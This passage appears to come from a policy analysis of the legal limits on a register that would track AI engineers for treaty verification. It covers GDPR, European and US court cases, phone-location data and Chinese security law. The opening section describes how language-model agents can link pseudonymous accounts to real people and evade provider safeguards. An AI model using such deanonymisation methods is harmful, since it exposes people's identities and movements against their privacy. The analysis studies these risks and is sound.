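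They also tried the agent on people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. A researcher named Li had already identified 6 of 24 interviewees by matching their projects to published papers. The agent identified 9 of the 33 who had discussed past research, and apparently misidentified two more. The researchers relied on their own judgment for these figures because they could not confirm the identities.

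A verification body would more often start with a name and look for the account. For this task, Lermen and colleagues searched for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They had a model summarise each person's activity, then used software to find the 100 accounts most similar to each profile. A second model picked one account or none, and a third checked the choice and rated its confidence. With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, the method found 45% of the accounts, although another test with the same number of candidates found only 33%. An older technique that compared attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages found 0.1%.

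Everyone in this experiment had an account to find, which would not be true of the register. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of matches that are right:

share right = pT / (pT + pM + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of people who have an account. Of those people, the method matches a share T to the right account and a share M to the wrong one. Of the people without an account, it matches a share F to someone else's. Suppose T is 45%, M is 0.5% and F, an invented figure, is 1%. If everyone has an account, about 99% of the matches are right. If only one engineer in 20 has an account, 70% are right. In that case, the method would match 112 of the 5,000 people on the register correctly and put a stranger's posts in the files of 49 others.

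A more cautious threshold would reduce these errors but find fewer accounts. The researchers estimated from Reddit histories they had split in two that a simpler version of the method could keep 90% of its matches correct even if only one account in 10,000 had a counterpart. It would then find about 9% of the true matches.

The success rates may be lower for people who try to stay anonymous, since users who openly link their accounts probably reveal more about themselves. But the experiments used models such as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could block such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

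Under the GDPR, information is personal if someone could identify the individual by means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost and time. A search that costs a few dollars is easier to describe as reasonably likely than one that takes an investigator a day, so as searches become cheaper, more pseudonymous posts may count as personal data, even before anyone has identified who wrote them.

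### Coded data after EDPS v SRB

The leading case on coded data arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023.

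The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2025 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). It held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so a regulator need not analyse the opinion's content or effects to establish this. It also held that coded data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But it found that the duty to inform people depends on what the original controller knew when it collected the data, not on what the recipient can work out.

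The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court and the parties then withdrew it. The law firm Lewis Silkin says in its commentary *It's nothing personal* (2025) that the Court of Justice's judgment remains binding despite the withdrawal.

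EU regulators have begun to apply it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) accepts that the same data may be anonymous for one holder but not for another. Another law firm's summary, William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, describes two of the criteria. Nobody should be able to link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset, or to draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. If data fails a criterion, the controller must examine whether the failure makes identification possible in practice.

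Suppose the verification body replaced the names on the staff register with codes and gave a copy to an outside analyst. The copy would remain personal data for the body, which held the key. It would almost certainly be personal data for the analyst too, who could find a paper's authors by searching for its title. Even if the body deleted the papers column, the analyst could still compare employers, roles and cities with LinkedIn profiles. The coding would protect the engineers only if the body also removed or blurred the details that make each career recognisable.

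An AI company might instead send coded staff records to the body and keep the key. If the body had no realistic way to identify anyone, the records might be anonymous for the body. The company would still have to tell its engineers about the transfer, because it knew who they were when it collected the data.

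## Tracking where people go

Few researchers publish all their movements, so a verification body would need records from airlines, phone apps or data brokers to fill in the city and travel columns of the staff register, or to monitor "whereabouts" as MIRI's older draft treaty proposes. European and American courts protect such records more strongly than a public job title. But the courts also let governments track people in some circumstances, and one European ruling allowed it for people under no suspicion.

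### Sources of movement data

| Source | What it can show | Who can lawfully get it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone locations from apps | Where a phone has been, often to within a few metres | In most of the United States, anyone to whom a broker will sell; in the EU, usually only those covered by the user's consent |
| Airline passenger records | Name, route, dates, payment details and travelling companions | Airlines, and the border and police agencies to which they must send the records |
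| Flight trackers | The position of an aircraft | Anyone |
| Conference attendance | Speakers and authors, and sometimes everyone who registered | Anyone, for the programme; the organiser, for the registration list |
| Social media posts | Where someone was, or claims to have been | Anyone who can see the post, subject to the platform's terms and privacy law |

Passenger records would be the best source for the travel column, but a private institute has no lawful way to get them in bulk. EU law requires airlines to send them to a national police unit, which may use them only against terrorism and a list of serious crimes. The list includes industrial espionage but not secretly training an AI model, so governments would need a new law to use the records for verification. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries may not keep every passenger's records for five years. To keep a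 record longer than six months, they need objective evidence connecting the passenger with terrorism or serious crime.

American border officials receive the records of flights to and from the United States. American agencies have also bought records of domestic trips from the Airlines Reporting Corporation, a clearing house for ticket sales that several large airlines own. The corporation told members of Congress in November 2025 that it would end the programme.

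No single government has records of every trip. If an engineer flies from Shanghai to Almaty, the records are in China and Kazakhstan. The Chinese government, which restricts foreign travel by some AI staff, would probably know about the trip, but it would have no reason to tell inspectors if the engineer was working on a secret government project.

Flight trackers pick up the position signals that aircraft broadcast, so they can follow a company's private jet, but they do not show who is on board. Conference programmes name people, but mostly those who are working openly.

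Phone data are more revealing. Many apps pass a phone's location to advertising companies, and brokers collect and resell it. The data usually contain an advertising number instead of a name, but a phone that is at one address every night and at an AI company's office every weekday is easy to match to an employee. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users.

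### Article 8 and the Russian travel database

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. It binds the authorities of 46 European states, including the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. People who have lost in their national courts can take a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU institution.

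When an authority has interfered with someone's private life, the Strasbourg court finds a violation of Article 8 unless the interference passes a three-part test. First, the interference must have a basis in law, and that law must be accessible and clear enough for people to foresee its effects. Second, the interference must serve a legitimate aim, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. Third, it must be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it answers a pressing social need, the authority has given relevant and sufficient reasons for it, and it is proportionate to the aim.

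A system much like the register's travel column failed on the first part in *Shimovolos v. Russia*, a 2011 European Court of Human Rights case. Sergey Shimovolos ran a human rights organisation in Nizhny Novgorod. In March 2007 the police entered his name in a "Surveillance Database", under the heading "Human Rights Activists". Whenever someone in the database bought a train or plane ticket, the transport police received an automatic alert. The Interior Ministry had set up the underlying system in 1999 to catch wanted criminals, and in 2005 it ordered that potential extremists be added. Shimovolos cited press reports that the database held more than 3,800 people, most of them members of human rights and opposition groups.

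That May he bought a ticket to Samara, where opposition groups planned a rally during a summit between Russia and the EU. The police checked his documents three times on the train and again when he got off. They then took him to a police station and asked about his trip and the people he knew in the city. They had suspected him of carrying extremist literature, but he had no luggage.

The Russian courts found no intrusion into his private life, because the database recorded only trips made for professional or public activities. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that security services interfere with private life when they systematically collect and store data about a person, even if the data concern only their work or movements in public. By that reasoning, a European government that kept the staff register would have to justify the employer column as well as the travel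 column.

Russia could not show that the database had a proper basis in law, because the ministry had never published the order that created it. Nobody outside the government could find out why a name was added, who decided to add it, how long it stayed there or what prevented abuse. The judges accepted that police need not warn people before watching them in secret, but held that the public must be able to read the rules. Because of this failure, the court did not need to consider whether the database had a legitimate aim or was necessary.

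A European state that joined an AI agreement could avoid Russia's mistake by publishing a law that governs tracking. The law would have to define whom the state may track, with what data and for how long, so copying the MIRI draft's open-ended list of ways to monitor researchers would not be enough.

The court also found that the police had detained Shimovolos unlawfully. The Convention allows an arrest to prevent a specific offence, but not a general policy of prevention against a group the authorities consider dangerous. Being on the register would not justify arresting an engineer either.

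Governments find it easier to justify tracking a particular suspect. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that German police could fix a GPS receiver to a car for about three months while they investigated a series of bombings. The purpose of the tracking matters too. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Moscow police found social media pictures of a man protesting alone on the metro, then apparently used facial recognition to identify and locate him. The court found violations of his right to private life and freedom of expression, although anyone could have seen the pictures.

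### Athletes who must report where they are

Professional athletes have to tell anti-doping agencies where they will be, even if nobody suspects them of taking drugs. French players' unions, 99 team-sport professionals and the cyclist Jeannie Longo challenged this duty at the European Court of Human Rights, which unanimously ruled against them in *National Federation of Sportspersons' Associations and Unions (FNASS) and Others v. France* (2018).

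Under the French rules, the national anti-doping agency chose a testing pool from elite and professional athletes and people sanctioned in the previous three years. The pool contained 556 people in 2011 and 728 in 2012. Every quarter, each of them submitted a schedule covering every day, including weekends and holidays. For each day, they named a place and a one-hour period between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. when they would be available for an unannounced test. They could usually change the place until 5 p.m. the day before, and testers came to their homes only with their consent. Three failures to comply within 18 months led to a sanction.

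The World Anti-Doping Agency, which intervened in the case, argued that athletes remained free for the other 23 hours of the day. But the court found that the information covered all the public and private places the athletes went to, and that having to supply it reduced their personal autonomy. It accepted that most workers have no comparable obligations.

It nevertheless found that the scheme passed all three parts of the test. The rules were public and precise, and athletes could comment before entering the pool and appeal to a court afterwards. The scheme protected health and the rights of competitors who did not take drugs. On necessity, the judges relied on reports by the French Senate and the national medical academy about the dangers of doping. Some drugs disappear from the body within days or even hours but improve performance for much longer, so tests at competitions miss them.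 Many governments had also agreed on surprise testing through a UNESCO convention and the World Anti-Doping Code. A place in the pool lasted one year, and the agency had to review an athlete's situation before renewing it.

The athletes argued that the tests caught hardly anyone. They cited a study of nine European countries in which 13,738 tests during competitions produced 222 positive results (1.6%), and 17,166 tests outside competitions revealed 28 violations (0.16%). The court replied that the low numbers were due at least in part to deterrence. That is plausible for a testing programme with a long record, but a verification body could defend a useless register the same way, by claiming it found no secret projects because it had deterred them.

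### What the ruling left out

In *An exemplary illustration of the distinction between private life and data protection*, Kornbeck (2018) criticises the judgment for being "nearly silent on data protection issues". The judgment deals almost entirely with physical intrusion, such as the knock on the door and the hour at home. It barely addresses who may read the schedules, how long they are kept or how agencies secure them.

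Athletes could file their schedules in ADAMS, the World Anti-Doping Agency's database. In 2016 hackers broke into ADAMS and published athletes' confidential medical exemptions. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A file showing where 5,000 AI engineers would be for the next three months would be at least as attractive to a foreign intelligence service, which might want to recruit, threaten or follow them.

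In a commentary on the ruling, Van de Graaf (2018) objects that the judges made the athletes show that milder measures would work. The court had rejected testing only at training grounds because the athletes had not shown that this would be enough. If it treated engineers the same way, they would have to prove that inspectors could find secret projects by monitoring chips alone. They could hardly do so, because governments hold the best evidence about inspection methods.

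Van de Graaf also warns against treating intrusion as normal because someone chose a particular career or earns a lot. One of the athletes in the case was a footballer with a salary of up to six figures, and some AI researchers earn far more. Bestagno (2018), in *Regulation of Sport Activities and Right to Respect to Private Life*, finds that the court has given more weight to the public interest than to athletes' privacy in its few cases about professional sport. Those decisions could help a government defend similar duties for another small, well-paid profession.

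### From athletes to engineers

The athletes' case is the strongest European precedent for monitoring engineers who are not suspected of anything. It shows a government can impose heavy duties on a few hundred people because of their profession, if the danger is serious and the rules are clear. The analogy is weaker when it comes to how the information would be used.

Athletes report their whereabouts so that testers can find them and take samples, and the laboratory results are the evidence of doping. No sample can show that an engineer has worked on a secret training run, so the register would have to use engineers' movements as evidence. Inspectors could hold a surprise interview during a declared hour, but an engineer could spend that hour at home and the rest of the day at a secret data centre. Athletes cannot hide doping so easily, because the drug stays in their bodies after they leave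 the gym.

Surprise inspections are also less obviously needed, because a large training run lasts for weeks and its chips and power connections remain afterwards. Surprise would be more useful against a small research team that could delete its files in an afternoon, but inspectors would need to know which team to visit.

An athlete who files a false schedule usually acts alone or with a coach. In a secret AI project, the employer or the government would probably write the false schedule, and the engineer might be unable to refuse. Sanctioning engineers for missed appointments could therefore punish them for obeying their own government.

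The French scheme at least let athletes see and correct what they submitted. A register that collected their past trips from airlines and phones would do so without informing them, and would cover every hour of the day. The European Court of Human Rights distinguished the athletes' duties from electronic tagging partly because the athletes chose the place themselves, a reason that would not apply to a phone's location history.

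A scheme modelled closely on the French one might pass the Article 8 test if an international agreement created a real need for interviews. It would have a published law, one-year terms, a right of appeal and a single daily appointment. But the court also gave weight to the international consensus against doping, and there is no similar consensus yet on monitoring AI researchers.

### Publishing a name

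In July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union added further limits under EU law when it ruled on Austria's practice of naming athletes who had broken anti-doping rules. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026) arose from complaints by four athletes. Austrian anti-doping bodies had published online, or were about to publish, their names, their sports, and the length of their bans and the reasons for them.

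The judges first confirmed that the GDPR applies to such publication. A year earlier, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General Spielmann* (2025), the court's adviser had considered it contrary to EU law to name every professional athlete who breaks the rules, because each case must be considered on its own circumstances. The judges, however, allowed the practice in principle. They accepted that publishing names deters other athletes and warns sponsors and employers better than anonymous reports would. But the law must let the anti-doping body weigh the interests in an individual case before it publishes, unless its general exceptions already ensure a proportionate result.

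The judges also ruled that a name may stay online only until the ban ends, or until the athlete would clearly be too old to compete, if that comes first. They called publication a serious interference because it can stigmatise someone in front of an unlimited audience, and other websites can copy the information and keep it after the original is gone.

These athletes had already broken a rule, whereas nearly everyone on the staff register would be innocent, so naming an engineer as a suspect would be much harder to defend. Even after inspectors proved a violation, naming the company or government would usually provide most of the deterrence. The court noted that famous athletes have a special responsibility, so a verification body might have a better case for naming a project's chief scientist than a junior engineer.

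The ruling also affects the travel column. The judges held that the name of a banned substance can count as health data if someone could combine it with other information to work out the athlete's state of health. By the same reasoning, a series of trips to a cancer clinic would be health data even if the register contained only addresses and dates.

Athletes can complain to a data protection regulator before publication if there are specific signs that it is about to happen. An engineer in Paris who learned that a list of suspects was about to appear online could probably do the same.

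### Phone locations and the Fourth Amendment

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. For decades, courts held that it did not cover most information people had voluntarily given to a company, such as the numbers they dialled. The Supreme Court limited this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Investigators of a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of records showing which mobile phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, almost 13,000 locations in all. They had a court order but not a warrant, which requires probable cause (good reason to expect evidence of a crime). The Court held, by five votes to four, that collecting the records was a search and generally required a warrant.

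*Carpenter* involved months of data. In the next case, *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court considered whether a few hours of data were enough to count as a search (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). The police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones near the scene at the time. Google first supplied coded data on 19 accounts. The police narrowed these down and asked for the names behind three, including Okello Chatrie's.

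On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Chatrie had switched on Google's location history, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It made no difference that the police had sought only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026).

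The police had a warrant, and the Court left the lower courts to decide whether it was valid. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) says the open questions are probable cause and particularity, the rule that a warrant must describe specifically what the police may search. A geofence covers everyone near a place, so it is hard to show probable cause for each phone.

American agencies could try a geofence around a suspected secret data centre to see which specialists had been there. After *Chatrie*, they would normally need a valid warrant to demand that data for a criminal investigation, or to demand the location history of a named engineer flagged by the register. A judge would be unlikely to find probable cause from a flag alone, because only about 7% of the people flagged in the earlier example had worked on a hidden project. These limits protect people in the United States, including most foreign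 residents, but an engineer in Shanghai with no substantial connection to the United States cannot normally rely on them.

### Buying locations from brokers

American agencies have often bought location data instead of getting a warrant for it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data anyone could buy. Its analysts had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the locations of phones in the United States. Immigration and border agencies bought similar data, and in 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that they had not followed the department's privacy rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to prohibit such purchases without a court order, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

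*Chatrie* may make the agencies' position harder to defend. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the Court's finding that people reasonably expect privacy in records of their phone's location. An engineer could argue that this expectation still applies when the government buys the records. The government would answer that police in *Chatrie* demanded the data, whereas a broker sells it voluntarily. Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* involved a purchase, so the dispute remains open.

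The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has restricted the sellers instead. In 2024 it announced settlements with four companies that it accused of unfair practices, including selling or using location data without proper consent:

| Company | Settlement announced | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| X-Mode Social, later Outlogic | January 2024 | May not sell or share sensitive locations |
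| InMarket Media | January 2024 | May not sell or license precise location data |
| Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel | December 2024 | May not sell, disclose or use sensitive locations, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement |
| Mobilewalla | December 2024 | May not sell sensitive locations or keep data from advertising auctions for other purposes |

The sensitive places include clinics, places of worship and union offices. An AI company's headquarters or a data centre would not normally qualify, so the orders would protect data about an engineer's visit to a hospital but not about their commute. X-Mode must also take steps to stop its customers from using the data to identify particular people, which anyone compiling a staff register would need to do. Venntel supplied government agencies, and the exception in its order permits at least some of that business.

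The orders bind only these companies. Maryland and Oregon have gone further by banning the sale of precise location data, but a verification body's supplier could still find sellers in other states. If the body tracked engineers in Europe, the supplier would need a legal basis under the GDPR, and consent that an engineer gave to a weather app would not cover inspectors' use of the data.

### The phones near the Wuhan laboratory

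Phone data may reveal little about what a laboratory is doing, even when an analyst can buy it lawfully. A 30-page report that circulated in the US Congress in May 2020 claimed that a "hazardous event" at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in October 2019 had released the virus that causes COVID-19. Staff at a unit of the defence contractor Sierra Nevada produced the report. The Daily Beast's *Busted* describes how they used phone locations, satellite pictures and social media posts to look for changes in the institute's routine.

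The analysts first worked out what they considered a normal pattern of phones entering and leaving the laboratory. They found no activity between 6 and 24 October, and inferred that an accident had closed the site. They also found no phones on a nearby road between 14 and 19 October, which they attributed to roadblocks. As further support, they claimed that the institute had cancelled a conference in November.

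The data came from at most seven phones. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on open-source analysis who reviewed the report for The Daily Beast, found that most months had two or fewer. No phones appeared in March or April 2019, yet nobody inferred an accident that spring. The October gap also began during a national holiday week. One or two people could have taken leave, fallen ill or lost their phones.

In the forum post *The E-PAI report on the Origins of COVID-19*, Mendel counted only about three appearances on one of the charts between August and October. A gap means little at that rate. If phones appear at random once every 30 days on average, any given 18-day period has about a 55% chance of containing none. Mendel suggested that the device might have belonged to a security guard who was working elsewhere for a few weeks.

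The evidence about the road had a different weakness. The analysts compared six days of traffic with nine months of accumulated traffic, so the six days would look emptier even if nothing had changed. Mendel pointed out that they also had not checked the surrounding area, so they could not tell a local roadblock from a citywide fault in the data. Satellite pictures from 15 and 17 October showed vehicles near the institute and construction work that could explain any closures. An investigator at Bellingcat, an open-source investigations organisation, found selfies that a Pakistani scientist had taken at the conference.

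These objections mean that the phone data could not show whether anything went wrong at the institute. With more phones, records from the same weeks in earlier years and a comparison with nearby workplaces, the analysts could have ruled out some innocent explanations. They would still have needed other evidence to find out why people stayed away.

A verification body would face the same problem if six engineers' phones stopped appearing at an AI company's office in March. The engineers might have joined a secret project, but they might also have started working from home or refused an app permission to use their location. The broker might also have lost a supplier. If all six had installed the same app, one change to its settings could remove all their phones from the data at once.

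An unexpected cluster of phones is usually more informative than the absence of an expected one. In 2018 observers found military bases in Syria and Afghanistan on a public map from the exercise app Strava. The map did not name users, but soldiers' running routes stood out because almost nobody else in those areas used the app. A similar cluster at a remote industrial site could give inspectors a reason to examine satellite pictures or electricity use. However, the Pentagon responded within months by banning location tracking on devices in operational areas, and a government hiding a data centre could impose the same rule before its staff arrived.

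## Chinese law and limits on sending data between China and the United States

Chinese developers supplied 544 of the 2,708 names on the six contributor lists, or about 20%. If the staff register had the same proportions, roughly 1,000 of its 5,000 entries would describe people at Chinese companies. China's privacy law resembles the GDPR and gives these engineers some rights against a foreign collector. But China's national-security laws, which are vague about what counts as secret, pose a greater risk to collectors. People in China who supply the data face the most danger. The United States restricts sales of Americans' location data to China, which would complicate any register that both governments could read.

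### The Personal Information Protection Law

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Creemers and Webster, 2021) is a full English translation. Article 3 extends the law to organisations abroad that analyse or assess the activities of people inside China, so an institute in Washington would have to follow it when tracking engineers in Shanghai, but generally not when tracking Chinese citizens in California. Article 53 requires such an institute to set up an office or appoint a representative in China and report the name to regulators, so an institute looking for secret Chinese government projects would have to identify itself to that government.

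Article 13 lists the grounds for using personal information, including consent, managing employees, legal duties, emergencies and news reporting in the public interest. It has no equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interests ground, so a private collector could not justify collecting the data by arguing that the danger of undeclared training outweighed the engineers' privacy. Without consent or a Chinese law specifically allowing the collection, the collector's best option would be the ground for information that is already public.

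Article 27 allows anyone to use such information "within a reasonable scope" unless the person refuses, but the collector needs consent if the use would have a major influence on the person's rights and interests. A study of where AI researchers trained could probably meet these conditions. A register that helps inspectors decide whom to interview would affect the people in it much more, so it would probably need their consent. The right to refuse is also stronger than the GDPR's right to object, which a controller can override if it has compelling grounds. Article 27 contains no such override, so on paper the register's operator would have to remove an engineer in Beijing who asked to leave it.

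A stricter rule applies to the travel column because Articles 28 and 29 class location tracking as sensitive information and require separate consent for it. A general agreement to a company's privacy policy is not enough.

A verification body might instead ask Chinese AI companies for their staff records. A company that sends personal information abroad must normally tell its employees who will receive it and why, and obtain their separate consent. Since March 2024, a company has been able to send non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people a year without an official security assessment or a standard contract, and the register would cover fewer people than that. Sending location histories still requires a standard contract or certification, even for a handful of people.

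Article 41 is a more serious obstacle. It bars companies from giving personal information stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies without approval from the Chinese authorities. It is unclear whether an international verification body would count as such an agency, but an American government department investigating violations probably would. Article 41 is therefore more likely to apply to MIRI's revised draft, in which American and Chinese officials conduct the interviews, than to the older one.

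In serious cases, regulators can fine an organisation up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its annual revenue. They would struggle to collect this from an institute with no assets in China, but Article 42 lets them ban people from supplying it with personal information. Criminal law is a greater threat to the institute's suppliers. Under a 2017 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecutors, illegally obtaining or selling 50 location records is normally enough for a criminal conviction. The threshold for ordinary personal information is 5,000 items. Prison sentences run up to three years, or seven in especially serious cases.

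### Data security, espionage and state secrets

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers all recorded information, even if it does not identify anyone. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give any data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies without approval. Staff records with the names removed would therefore fall outside the privacy law but still be subject to this restriction.

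The law also allows companies to send "important data" abroad only after a security assessment. Officials could put lists of leading AI staff in this category. Under the 2024 transfer rules, companies need not treat data as important until a regulator has notified them or published a notice. This gives them some certainty, but a regulator that objected to a transfer could issue a notice at any time.

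Until July 2023, China's Counter-Espionage Law covered state secrets and intelligence. An amendment that took effect that month extended it to other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define. Buying such material for a foreign organisation, or illegally providing it, can count as espionage. The criminal law separately punishes anyone who supplies intelligence to foreigners. A 2001 court interpretation defines intelligence as matters affecting national security that are not yet public or that, under the relevant rules, should not be made public.

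These definitions make it hard to know whether a compilation of public facts is safe. For example, a dozen engineers who specialise in large training runs might each list the same new city on a public profile, but nobody may have published the fact that they all moved there. An analyst in Shanghai who noticed the pattern and sent it to inspectors could be passing on intelligence, even though every entry was public.

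The Law on Guarding State Secrets lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret. A revision in force since May 2024 added rules on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval before travelling abroad, and the law can restrict them for a period after they leave the job.

### What has happened to investigators

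The closest precedent for the register's travel column is the case of Peter Humphrey and Yu Yingzeng, a British and American couple who ran ChinaWhys, a firm that investigated people and companies for foreign clients. In August 2014 a Shanghai court sentenced Humphrey to two and a half years in prison and Yu to two years for illegally obtaining Chinese citizens' personal information. They had bought household registrations, phone records and border-crossing records, and the travel column would require the same kind of data. None of these records were public, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat copying public profiles.

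Xue Feng's case is more worrying for people who collect facts that seem harmless. Xue, an American geologist, arranged the sale of a database of Chinese oil wells to the research firm IHS. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison for obtaining and supplying state secrets. His defence said that the database was on the open market and that officials classified it only after the sale.

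In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees. The last of them were released two years later. The city's statistics bureau fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval, but the authorities never said publicly what information, if any, had led to the raid. A foreign organization that questioned engineers in China could need the same approval.

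In May 2023, Chinese state security officers raided offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connects clients with industry experts. State television reported that one expert, a researcher at a state-owned company, had received a six-year sentence for passing on secrets. Many of the staff on the register could face similar accusations if they discussed their work with inspectors.

China has also restricted foreign access to some sources. In the spring of 2023 CNKI, the country's largest academic database, cut off many foreign institutions from its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Such restrictions could mean that the register's papers column has to rely on the error-prone international catalogues.

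China has sanctioned several foreign research firms, though apparently none specifically for profiling AI researchers. In December 2023 it sanctioned Kharon, an American firm that had investigated Xinjiang, and barred people in China from dealing with it. In October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce put 14 foreign entities on its unreliable entity list, including TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, and Recorded Future, which analyses cyber threats. The ministry cited military and technological cooperation with Taiwan, malicious remarks about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Adds More Foreign Entities to Unreliable Entity List* (2025).

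The third reason could easily cover a firm that helped inspectors find a secret project at a Chinese company. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), people and organisations in China may not send the listed entities data or sensitive information. If a vendor for the staff register were added to the list, it would lose its lawful sources in China, and its analysts might lose the right to enter the country.

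### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

Travel limits on AI staff at private companies were first reported in early 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the controls at DeepSeek to early 2026, possibly because stricter controls began then.

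By May 2026, government agencies were requiring some staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies to get approval for foreign trips, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September the requirement began to apply to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) cautions that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the rule covers every restricted person's family. All three reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people need approval.

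China's State Council has also issued a regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, that lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum period for these bans. Article 6, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), requires officials to give the person written reasons, except where this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because of this exception, some engineers might learn of a ban only at the airport.

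The regulation does not explain the exit approvals reported since May. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that it applies only after a violation, that a person's job or employer alone is not a reason to stop them leaving, and that it creates no new general system of exit approvals. The controls on AI staff therefore seem to depend on other powers or on informal pressure. Exit bans predate the regulation. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note by a Japanese centre for trade controls, cites reports that in March China barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving while Meta was trying to buy the company. CISTEC believes the new regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis.

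These controls make foreign travel a poor indicator of who is working on a hidden project. Suppose 10 of 1,000 engineers at Chinese companies are on such a project, and 8 of them stop attending conferences abroad. If 10% of the other 990 also stop for ordinary reasons, the signal flags 107 people, of whom about 7% are on the project. If travel limits instead keep 60% of the others at home, it flags 602 people, of whom about 1.3% are on the project, barely better than the 1% expected from choosing names at random. These numbers are invented, but any rule that keeps most specialists in the country will have a similar effect.

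A trip that does take place also becomes harder to interpret, because it may show only that officials approved it. A secret project inside China needs no foreign travel, so the useful records would be those of domestic flights and trains, which the Chinese government can obtain far more easily than any foreign body can. The government must also have some way of deciding whose trips need approval. Its list of strategically important engineers would probably be a better guide than a register compiled from contributor lists, but China would probably classify it.

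The same controls affect interviews. A Chinese engineer might need permission to meet inspectors in Geneva, and could break technology-export rules by answering their questions. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad. An engineer who cooperated with inspectors without clear authorisation could face an exit ban.

### The American rule on bulk data

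American restrictions concern who receives the data. The Department of Justice warns in a fact sheet that hostile governments can buy Americans' location, health and financial data and use them to study people's habits and money troubles. The department's rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), took effect in April 2025. It names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

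The rule prohibits data brokerage (sales, licences and similar commercial deals) that would give these countries, or "covered persons" connected with them, access to large amounts of sensitive data. The threshold is more than 1,000 American devices in 12 months for precise location, more than 10,000 people for health or financial data, and more than 100,000 people for linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number. The rule usually allows contracts with Chinese suppliers, employees or investors that involve such data if the American side meets government security requirements.

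The rule would mostly not cover the first columns of the register, because it excludes information that is lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media, which should include published papers and open profiles. It would rarely cover the city column either, because location is "precise" only if it places a person or device within 1,000 metres. It would cover a history of phone locations, and the register would include far more than 1,000 people in the United States. Replacing their names with codes would not exempt the data, because the rule also applies to encrypted data and, unlike the GDPR, to anonymised data.

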